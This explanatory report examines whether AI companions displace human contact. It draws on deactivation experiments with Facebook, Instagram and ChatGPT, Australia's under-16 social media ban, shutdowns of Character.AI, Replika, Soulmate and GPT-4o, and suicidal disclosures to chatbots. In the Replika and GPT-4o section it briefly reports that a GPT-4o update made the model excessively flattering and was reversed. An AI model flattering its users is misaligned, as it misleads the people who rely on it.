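A person with few contacts often has bad alternatives to an AI companion. Of the 15 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed, 14 described specific gaps in their human relationships that the chatbot filled. One was a divorced man who was tired of keeping up a front with other people. Manoli and colleagues conclude that users treat chatbots as supplements to human relationships. This is evidence that companion use adds to human contact rather than replaces it, although users may not notice or want to admit that they see their friends less.

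*Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, describes people who defended AI companionship by citing isolation after migration, relationships they couldn't safely leave, or a lifetime of exclusion they linked to being neurodivergent. They considered a companion better than the alternatives they had. Their circumstances can't be verified from the comments.

People with few contacts may also have the most to lose. Suppose a companion takes up 20 minutes a day that its user would have spent with other people. A user who sees friends for three hours a day would hardly notice, but one whose only contact is a daily 20-minute call with her sister would lose all of it, and the sister might eventually stop calling. People with no contact have none to lose, so the greatest danger may be to those with one or two relationships that are already fragile.

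The Reddit researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, whose experiences varied in a similar way. One man had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend because their talks kept dying out, and this may have helped him keep the friend. Another said his chatbot had advised him to seek out more people, which he couldn't do because there was nobody around.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

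If isolated people use companions more and companions harm them, the gap between isolated and well-connected people will grow. Two older theories about online contact differ on who benefits most. Under *social compensation*, people with few confidants gain most from an extra one. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* applies this idea to chatbots. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* explains *social enhancement*, in which people who already have good relationships are better at turning online contact into further benefits. For example, practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot might help a sociable user more than an isolated one, who might have nobody to have the real conversation with.

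The effect on the well-being gap depends on how many people in each group use companions and what happens to them:

**change in the gap = (share of well-connected people who use companions × effect on them) − (share of isolated people who use companions × effect on them)**

Suppose 20% of isolated people and 10% of well-connected people use a companion, and it lowers each user's well-being by 0.2 points. Average well-being falls by 0.04 points among isolated people and 0.02 among well-connected people, so the gap between the groups grows by 0.02. If the companion instead raises each user's well-being by 0.2 points, the gap shrinks by the same amount. Greater use among isolated people can therefore make society more or less equal, depending on the companion's net effect.

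There is reasonable evidence that isolated people turn to AI companions more. Folk and Dunn found that less connected people later increased their social use of chatbots. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, people were about three percentage points less likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship for each additional standard deviation in network size. That difference is substantial, since only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main purpose, but a survey of existing users can't show who starts using the product.

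The evidence that companions do more harm to isolated people is much weaker. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on Zhang's survey under a headline that suggests they do. But Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about equally strong for people with small and large social networks. Companionship use therefore didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends, or to be especially bad for people who lacked them.

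One result suggests that chatbots may partly compensate for a small social network. Zhang and colleagues found that having a large social network was less strongly associated with well-being among intensive chatbot users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the same result also means that intensive use was more strongly associated with *higher* well-being among people with small networks. The coefficient for intensity was 0.25 at an average network size, which implies about 0.36 for someone with a network one SD smaller and 0.14 for someone with a network one SD larger. If these associations were causal, intensive use would narrow the gap in well-being between people with small and large networks. They may not be causal, since isolated people who feel relatively well might have more energy for a new hobby.

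## Paying people to stop using Facebook or ChatGPT

Some of the Character.AI users whom researchers followed for a year had quit by the second survey, but they had chosen to, perhaps because their lives had improved. In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers choose at random who quits. They ask people who already use a service how much they would want to be paid to give it up. They keep the people whose price they can afford and pay a random group of them to stop for a few weeks. The others carry on, or stop only briefly. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions.

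People who keep using the product provide the first half of the formula for the net effect, the outcome with the product. Those who stop provide the second half, the outcome without it, because they choose how to fill the freed time. Some call a friend and others open another app, in the proportions they would in real life. In a laboratory experiment that tells people to watch YouTube or sit alone, researchers have to guess those proportions. The French trial of personal conversations with AI also avoided this guesswork, but it tested adding conversations, not stopping them.

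The main weakness of paying people to stop is that existing users have built habits around the service. If they miss it, the service looks more beneficial than it is. But people who expect a break to do them good may report that it did.

### Facebook and Instagram before two elections

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The main comparison covered about 1,600 people who were willing to stop for $102 or less. Stopping freed about an hour a day. Those who stopped said they spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and less time online overall.

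People who were paid to stop using Facebook saw their well-being improve by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised, so whether stopping was good for them depends partly on which outcome one cares about. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended.

Some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, this time with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered about a quarter of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The control group got $25 to stay off for only the first week.

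Because the control group also had to deactivate, everyone had agreed to do so and knew the study was about it. The two groups therefore had more similar reasons to drop out or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, the experiment measures only the effect of five additional weeks of deactivation.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) among people who gave up Facebook and 0.041 SD among those who gave up Instagram. These are small effects, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 who gave up Instagram had a larger improvement of 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

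Allcott and colleagues then analyzed the same data with the methods most social media studies use, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time. Both methods gave biased answers, sometimes in the wrong direction, and the bias was too inconsistent to correct for. Studies that follow companion users for months use very similar methods.

### Where the freed time went

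The 2018 experiment relied on what people said they did instead. In the 2020 experiment, more than a quarter of the participants let researchers track their phones. People who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only nine fewer minutes on their phones in total. About three-quarters of that time therefore went to other apps, including four minutes to Instagram. People who gave up Instagram spent the entire 20 minutes they saved on other apps.

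The 0.041 SD improvement is therefore roughly the difference between the effect of Instagram and the effect of the other things people do on their phones. If those other apps are also bad for people, giving up all of them might help more.

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) measured diversion directly. The participants, mostly from university subject pools, installed parental-control software on their Android phones. Of the 374 in the main experiment, 124 lost access to Instagram for a week or two, 127 lost YouTube, and the rest lost neither. Without Instagram, people spent 22.7% more time on other social apps. The increase was only about four minutes a day, or 18% of the roughly 23 minutes they had lost.

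The whole population of users lost access on 4 October 2021, when a faulty command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, reports an analysis with Dominik Rehse of how some 14,000 people in the US and Spain spent those hours on their devices. We can compare the three studies by dividing the fall in total device time by the time people lost on the missing service:

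| Study | What people lost | Fall in total phone or device time per minute lost |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Instagram | about 0 minutes |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook | 0.2 minutes |
| Valet | All Meta services, Spain | 0.4 minutes |
| Aridor | Instagram | 0.7 minutes |
| Aridor | YouTube | 1.2 minutes |
| Valet | All Meta services, US | 1.3 minutes |

A figure of 0 means people spent all the freed time on other apps, and 1 means they spent all of it off the device. A figure above 1 means they also used other apps less. Valet suggests that notifications from Meta's services bring people to their phones, where they then do other things. If someone usually picks up her phone to talk to a companion, taking the companion away could likewise reduce the time she spends on other apps.

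The two Instagram figures may not conflict, because Aridor's is imprecise. Its confidence interval for the change in phone time runs from a fall of 34 minutes a day to a rise of about one minute. The participants also differed, and the pandemic left people with fewer places to go in autumn 2020. Even for a single app, diversion shares therefore depend on who loses access and when.

What people switch to depends most on what they already do. During the outage, people who already used services outside Meta switched to them at around ten times the rate of those who didn't, who hardly switched at all. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of time allocation that predicts more diversion to activities that take up a large share of people's time. A companion user who loses her chatbot will therefore probably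 fall back on whatever else fills her evenings. If she already has friends she talks to, she may talk to them more, but she is unlikely to find new ones in a week.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues used the same method to study AI assistants between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They paid 306 of them to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites.

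Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for longer. They also met others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt they had more social support (0.10 SD). They didn't work noticeably more or less. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group.

The paper's abstract adds that they spent more time socialising. This difference was not statistically significant on average over the two weeks, but it grew from day to day, and that growth was significant. We might expect this if people need time to rearrange their lives. A shorter experiment could have missed the increase.

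Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. However, the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as that of giving up Facebook.

Giving up the tool made people less lonely even though they had mostly used it for work, possibly because they asked other people for help instead. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change, and 9% reported changes that were mixed or for the worse.

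The 7.7% counts only people who happened to mention asking someone else, and others may have done so without thinking it worth writing down. It also doesn't measure how many of their questions went to people and how many to a search engine, so it is not a diversion share.

These answers suggest that AI can displace human contact without the user noticing. Few people would count asking a chatbot instead of a colleague as a lost conversation. If such small exchanges matter, users' own accounts will understate how much chatbots replace people.

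### How far the result can be trusted

At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the 14-day group answered the survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the 14-day group expected an $80 bonus and the control group expected $5.71. If the people who dropped out of the control group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the break from AI look better than it was.

If the control group had responded at the same rate as the 14-day group, the additional people would have made up about 13.5% of its responses. To account for the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed (0.10 ÷ 0.135), and such a difference is implausibly large. But the result was only just statistically significant, and a difference of less than 0.1 SD would have been enough to make it non-significant. Zhao and colleagues also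 reweighted the final survey to correct for dropouts and got similar estimates, though reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

The follow-up results are even less certain, because only 442 people responded. The 0.10 and 0.16 SD figures come from different methods and partly different people, so the increase doesn't show that the benefit grew. If the benefit did last, continued abstinence might be one reason. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but the records some of them shared did not show a significant difference from the control group.

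The extension only blocked websites in Chrome, so participants could have used AI on their phones. It checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, but it couldn't detect the use of other assistants. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% fully complied as far as the researchers could tell. Cheating probably makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

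Participants' expectations are harder to rule out as an explanation, because everyone knew what they had given up. People who spend two weeks without AI for a study may pay more attention to their social lives or report them more favourably. The control group's one-day break only partly addresses this. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, but Zhao and colleagues say the company had no role in the study, and the result isn't one that a company selling AI assistants would hope for.

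### Why companion users might respond differently

Most participants were not companion users. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, someone who needs help with a spreadsheet may well ask a colleague, but a companion user who wants to talk late at night may have nobody else to turn to.

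Giving up an AI companion could therefore reduce loneliness by more than 0.10 SD for a user who has been neglecting her friends, but increase it for a user who has no friends. We can't tell from the average in Zhao and colleagues' study which kind of user is more common on Replika or Character.AI.

The $40 limit also excluded anyone who would have wanted more. People who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot would presumably ask for a lot more to give it up for two weeks, and they are the users critics of companions worry about most. A study of companion users with a similar limit would exclude many of them.

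Established habits may matter. Compared with the control group, stopping did more to reduce loneliness among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer than among newer users. Daily time spent on it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, in which case trials that give chatbots to new users would miss some of the harm. But people who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as having jobs where it is easy to ask a colleague instead.

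### Quitting alone and quitting together

A deactivation experiment measures what happens when one student gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it. She misses their messages and perhaps their invitations. If they all gave it up, they would organise their parties some other way, and she would hear about them.

Suppose an Instagram user would rate her week 6 out of 10 if everyone, including her, uses it, 5 if she alone quits, and 7 if nobody has it. An experiment that pays only her to quit would show that Instagram improves her week by one point. Compared with a world without Instagram, though, it makes her week one point worse. These results differ by two points because her week is that much worse when she alone is without Instagram than when nobody has it.

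Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They measured how much the platforms were worth to students, with real money at stake. The platforms made students better off when the measure assumed that everyone else kept using them, but worse off when it also counted the effects on people who don't use them.

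The researchers call this a trap. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), defines a trap as a situation where many people feel pressured to use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. Students may misjudge how they would feel if everybody quit, since few have experienced it. But the finding is a good reason not to treat people's continued use of a product, or the price they ask to give it up, as proof that they are better off because it exists.

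The 2021 outage shows some of what happens when everyone loses a service together. In the US, other social media absorbed only about 1% of the lost time in the first three hours but about 12% in the next three, apparently because people needed time to find an alternative and each other there. Six hours is too short to show where they would have settled, especially as most probably expected Facebook to come back. In the phone experiment, participants' friends still had Instagram. Aridor similarly notes that if everyone lost it for a long time, people could coordinate a move to other apps, so more of their time would go there.

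Companions don't connect their users to each other, so people don't miss social events by not using Replika. But other people's use could still affect a user's alternatives. If her friends spend their evenings talking to chatbots, they may be less available when she gives up hers. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI while nearly everyone they knew could still use it, so their colleagues had less reason to ask them questions. If everyone stopped, people might talk to each other more than the experiment suggests, or a few helpful colleagues might get tired of answering questions.

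Someone wondering whether to delete her companion app is in much the same position as a participant in a deactivation experiment. But when a government bans AI companions or a company shuts one down, many people lose access at once, including some who would not have given it up for $40 a week.

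## Bans and shutdowns: Australia, Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4o

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law applies to ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but not to AI companions. Some children who lose social media may start talking to a chatbot instead. If many did, social media and companions would seem to meet similar needs, and some companion users would probably turn to social media if they lost their chatbot. But the share of users who switch could be different in each direction.

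Platforms risk fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and their parents face no penalty, and children can still watch videos on sites that don't require a login.

### The first three months in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 around the end of 2025, before the age limit took effect, and again in March and April 2026. The figures below come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

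| What children reported | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Having an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Using a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Messaging at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Playing video games online every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Using Pinterest, which was not restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Children did not use AI chatbots, assistants or companions significantly more or less often than before. They also reported about as much sport, time with friends and sleep quality as before. At first glance, children who lost social media seem to have switched to messaging and games rather than AI. One parent said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the age limit began and set up a WhatsApp group.

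But only about 3% of the children, roughly 24, had lost all their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Another 10% had lost their accounts but still used the platforms without one. Even if a third of those 24 had taken up an AI companion, the share of companion users in the whole sample would have risen by just one percentage point. Enforcement was patchy, and half of the children who still had an account said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

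The survey also had no control group. The first round took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. Children did more homework in the second round, which the eSafety Commissioner thinks may be due to the time of year. They may also have messaged more because it was term time or because they were a few months older. The survey didn't separate chatbot use for homework from use for company, so a rise in the first could have hidden a fall in the second.

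For flavour bans, dividing the extra smokers by the lost vapers gave a rough diversion share. The same calculation here gives 11.8 ÷ 10.3, or 1.15 extra daily messagers for every child who no longer had an account. Since one child can't become more than one daily messager, some of the increase must have come from other children. Some may have kept their accounts but started messaging friends who had lost theirs. The increase was also evident only among girls, who used social media as often as before, while boys used it less often.

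### Asking teenagers about AI companions

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, asked teenagers whether they had spent more or less time with AI companions since the law took effect. Between 23% and 40% of each age group said less, and between 8% and 12% said more. This is some evidence against a large shift to companions. However, the answers rely on memory, and the age groups include people over 16, who could keep their accounts. Some teenagers who had never used a companion much may also have ticked "less" to mean "little".

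Because the study had no control group, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be very similar except that the law applies only to the younger group. But the analysis of daily social media use included only 49 teenagers below the cut-off and 38 above it. The estimated difference was about five percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to +83, wide enough to include almost any effect. Some of those just over 16 at the follow-up had also been 15 when the law took effect, so they could have lost accounts too.

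Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* reports that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors, who support the law, consider the removal of 4.7 million accounts immediate progress. Its writers also want the law to succeed, but they would rather judge it by total screen time. That measure is closer to the net effect, since a child who swaps an hour of TikTok for an hour of gaming spends just as long on screens. But the regulator didn't ask how much time children spent on social media before the law, so nobody can calculate the change from its survey.

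### How many teenagers stopped

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) compares Australian 14- and 15-year-olds with older Australian teenagers and with American teenagers. In March and April 2026, 63.8% of the Australian 14- and 15-year-olds surveyed had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27% of its would-be users had stopped (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). The estimate rises to 35% if the comparison is with Americans aged 14 and 15, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms. Neither comparison is ideal, since older teenagers may use social media more because of their age, and American teenagers may use it more for other reasons.

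Teenagers who had stopped using the platforms found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored than those who carried on. They also reported more quality time with friends and family in person, which may have replaced some of their time online. But the two groups probably differed to begin with. In a second survey by the same team, those still using the platforms had about twice as many Instagram followers on average (438 against 226). A teenager with fewer online friends may find it easier to stop, and might have been more bored anyway.

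On average, the under-16s in that second survey said they would stop using the platforms only once about two-thirds of their peers had. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore predicted that compliance would fall, and it did. By June only 6% were complying, and 92% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. If the researchers calculated compliance as before, about 98% of the comparison group must have used the platforms in June, up from 87%. The June sample may therefore have been keener on social media in general. But compliance also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who answered both times, so the sample probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

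Teenagers might be less likely to evade a ban on AI companions than one on social media. Of the teenagers still using social media, 42% said they did so because their friends did, a reason that doesn't apply to companions. But they could probably use a false birthdate or a parent's account to get back onto a companion app as easily as onto TikTok.

### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the heavy legal and regulatory pressure the company was under after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It also cites research in which some users found the loss of access highly distressing.

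In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some described distress when a platform changed or went down, and knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not prevent grief or guilt. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their results don't show how common these reactions are. They weren't studying the Character.AI ban.

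There seem to be no published data on where Character.AI's under-18 users went after the ban. Some may have claimed to be adults or moved to another companion app. Others may have confided in ChatGPT, scrolled through social media or talked to friends. Without knowing what share went to each alternative, nobody can say whether the ban left them better or worse off on average. If most moved to a rival app with weaker safeguards, the ban could have exposed them to more harm.

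The closest evidence comes from Soulmate, a companion app that shut down after about a week's notice. Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users around that time. Many described the loss as a death, and users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform, according to Do and colleagues. Users this attached may be most likely to replace one AI companion with another. But people who answer a survey about a shutdown are probably more attached than most, so the share of all Soulmate users who tried this could be much lower.

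### Thirty disruptions

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company ended or changed a companion that people were already using. In 11 cases, the company withdrew a service, a character or a model. The other changes ranged from message limits to new restrictions on romantic conversation. Safety or legal rules were a reason for 15 of the 30 cases, and commercial or organisational problems were a reason for 11.

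For 19 of these disruptions, the researchers had a clear start date and enough Reddit activity to measure the reaction. They used software to classify about 7.1 million posts and comments in forums about the affected products, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. They then estimated how the forums would have changed without it, using the earlier trend and three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. In simplified form, their model is:

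**distress on a given day = expected distress + immediate jump + (days since the disruption × daily change in the trend)**

The table shows the immediate jump for an average disruption. It also shows how much larger the jump was when the change removed or severely restricted something the relationship relied on, and when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. All figures are changes in the odds that a post expresses the feeling:

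| Feeling expressed | Average jump (95% interval) | Extra if the relationship was interrupted | Extra if there was no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% (0 to 21%) | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% (0 to 12%) | 12.3% | no clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% (−1 to 25%) | 45.6% | no clear difference |
| Loneliness | no clear change | 35.2% | 49.2% |
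| Depression | no clear change | 9.7% | 7.7% |

If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose by 0.23 SD. The intervals for suicidal thoughts and grief include zero, so their average increases are less certain than those for anxiety and stress.

Interrupting a relationship had its clearest effects on suicidal thoughts and loneliness. It also made grief-related language more positive, perhaps because people wrote affectionate farewells. Announcing a change properly made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression tended to rise in the days after poorly announced changes.

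Disruptions that affected children or other vulnerable people did not produce clearly larger reactions. This is weak reassurance about Character.AI's teenagers, because only nine of the original 30 cases involved such groups, and adults who had lost nothing could post in the same forums, which would make any effect on teenagers harder to detect.

### Whether the distress lasted

After an initial 5.8% jump, stress seems to have fallen by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would disappear after roughly 15 days. The extra loneliness when companies offered no practical help would disappear after about ten days. Both estimates are rough, and the one for stress is compatible with no decline at all. The researchers found no clear average decline in anxiety or suicidal thoughts within the 14 days, so we don't know how long those increases lasted.

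Distress may fade from a forum because distressed users stop posting, not because they feel better. The initial jump could also be misleading, because upset users have more reason to post than contented ones when a company removes a popular feature. The share of distressed posts could then rise without anyone becoming more distressed. The software might also mistake a user's claim that a company "killed" her companion for a sign of suicidal thoughts.

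The choice of cases probably makes disruptions look worse than they usually are. Do and colleagues included a change that left users with some access only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. With 19 disruptions and four characteristics to compare, a few unusual cases could also strongly influence which characteristics seem to matter.

### Replika and GPT-4o

A small technical change to an AI companion can be a large loss to users. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. People could still talk to their companions, but De Freitas and colleagues found that some felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the loss.

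In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it within days. Users still had the same model, so Do and colleagues don't count the update as an interruption of the relationship. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. ChatGPT still worked, and many people would have considered the new model an upgrade, but some users described losing a friend.

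### The withdrawal effect

Such grief doesn't show whether the companions were good or bad for people. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes feels terrible, partly because of withdrawal, but people also grieve when they lose something good, such as a close friend.

The immediate cost of taking a companion away has two parts:

**loss on removal = benefit of having the companion + withdrawal effect**

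The benefit of a companion is how much better off a user is with it than if she had never had one, and it can be negative. The withdrawal effect is how much worse off she is after losing it than if she had never had one. Studies of reactions to a shutdown measure only the sum of the two.

Suppose a user would rate her weeks 6 out of 10 if she had never had a companion. She rates them 5.5 with one and 4.5 for the first three weeks after losing it. The benefit is −0.5 and the withdrawal effect is 1.5, so removal makes each of those three weeks one point worse. A study that ended two weeks after the removal would make the companion look valuable, even though she would have been better off never having had it.

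If her weeks then return to 6, she gains half a point a week compared with keeping the companion, so after six more weeks she has made up the three points she lost. But if she has let friendships lapse and only recovers to 5, she never makes up the loss. In that case, never starting would have been best, but once she has started, keeping the companion is better than losing it.

To find out which of these is more common, researchers would have to follow former users for months and compare them with similar people who had never used a companion. The two-week trial without ChatGPT can't settle this, because most of its participants used ChatGPT for work and all of them had agreed to stop.

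Withdrawal distress counts as a harm of removing an AI companion, even when the companion itself was harmful. Later improvement doesn't always make up for that distress. If losing a companion leads someone to attempt suicide, that person isn't helped by the fact that most other users eventually feel better.

### Phasing a companion out

A company that decides its companion does more harm than good could start by closing it to new users, which would protect them from the harm without causing the distress of losing a companion. Existing users could keep access for a while, unless leaving the product running is more dangerous than removing it suddenly.

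Giving users notice probably helps. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before a conversation with an AI ended for good, especially if they were more attached to the AI. But losing a companion of several years is a much bigger event, and Soulmate's users grieved despite a week's notice. Reducing use gradually, as Character.AI did with its two-hour limit, also seems sensible, but there is no good evidence on whether it makes the final loss easier.

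When Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, turned to business customers, it let users export their conversations. Exports could make the loss of a companion easier to bear, and they make sense if a company is closing a harmless product for lack of money. But if the companion itself is the problem, a user who recreates it on a rival service from her chat history may avoid the withdrawal effect without escaping the harm. Helping users find other people to talk to would avoid this problem, though it is harder than offering an export feature.

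Age limits can work like a closure to new users, but only after some years. The Australian teenagers who lost accounts in 2025 had already built their social lives around them. Children who reach 13 without having had an account may miss it less, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, as long as their friends don't have accounts either. The eSafety Commissioner plans to survey the same children until late 2027, when the youngest will be about 12. If platforms enforce the limit by then, the results for those children will be a better guide to its long-term effects than the reactions of teenagers who lost their accounts.

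## People who tell a chatbot they are suicidal

Someone who tells a chatbot that she is suicidal might otherwise have called a crisis line, told a doctor or a friend, used a search engine, posted on a forum or told nobody. These alternatives vary in safety, from a friend who might stay the night to a stranger on a forum who might encourage her to kill herself.

### Whom people tell

Many people with suicidal thoughts never tell anyone. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, surveyed adults in five US states. Of the 1,074 who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 23% had told nobody. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (2018) puts the share at 48%, and reports that people with few social contacts were more likely to keep quiet. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics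 of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, found that 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had told someone, but some of them were presumably in hospital because they had told someone.

Rodriguez's 23% are the participants who had never told anyone. Someone who told one person years ago isn't counted among them, so the share who would tell nobody on a particular night is probably higher. The table shows whom the other participants had told and how they rated the response, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful). Many had told more than one person.

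| Whom they told | Share of those who told anyone | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, friend or relative | 65.5% | 3.74 |
| Mental health professional | 34.8% | 4.01 |
| Doctor or general practitioner | 10.3% | 3.88 |
| Suicide prevention hotline | 5.5% | 3.73 |

Most people would therefore probably not have contacted a crisis line otherwise, even though lines such as 988 in the US answer calls and texts at any hour. Seeing a clinician is often not a realistic alternative either. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four in ten teenagers with major depression in the past year had received no mental health care. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness went without treatment in 2024.

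McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63% of those had told nobody that they did so, though they may have told someone how they felt. Parents could easily miss these conversations. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Reddit posts about young people's AI companions, 27% of teenagers' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with 5% of parents' posts.

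### Why they choose a chatbot

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI was a wish not to burden or worry another person (62%). Fewer said they had nobody they trusted to talk to (40%) or couldn't afford professional help (31%). About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

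Most participants (71%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. This figure can't be generalized to everyone who confides in chatbots, because a diagnosed condition was one way to qualify for the survey. Sixteen percent used AI as their only support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI had replaced other support for these people or they had none to begin with.

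In a small study, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would go for help with suicidal thoughts. Participants were less willing to go to a chatbot than to people they knew or to professionals. Those who were more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources, so for some of them the most likely alternative to a chatbot may be an online forum rather than someone they know.

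### Why 0.15% and 5.3% don't compare

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI seems not to have published a newer estimate; Varadarajan and colleagues still cited this one in November 2026.

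*Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article about changes at OpenAI and Character.AI, sets this figure against the 5.3% of Americans who had suicidal thoughts in 2024, which it calls "far higher". A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT users are unusually safe, but the two figures measure different things:

| | ChatGPT figure | American figure | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|---|---|
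| Period | One week | One year | The same period |
| What counts | Signs of planning or intent | Any suicidal thoughts | The same definition |
| How it came to light | Users told a chatbot, and OpenAI's system noticed | People presumably told researchers | The same questions, asked in the same way |
| Who | Weekly users worldwide | Americans | Users and non-users of similar age in the same country |

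The whole gap could come from comparing a weekly figure with a yearly one. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week of the year. If the 0.15% are always the same people, the yearly figure is also 0.15%. If they are different people every week, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, which is more than 5.3%. The true yearly figure could be anywhere in between.

OpenAI's figure also depends on what share of suicidal users tell the chatbot. It would be 0.15% whether 0.3% of users had suicidal plans in a given week and half of them told ChatGPT, or 1.5% had such plans and one in ten told it. Users' ages matter too, since 20.4% of American high-school students said in a 2023 government survey that they had considered attempting suicide.

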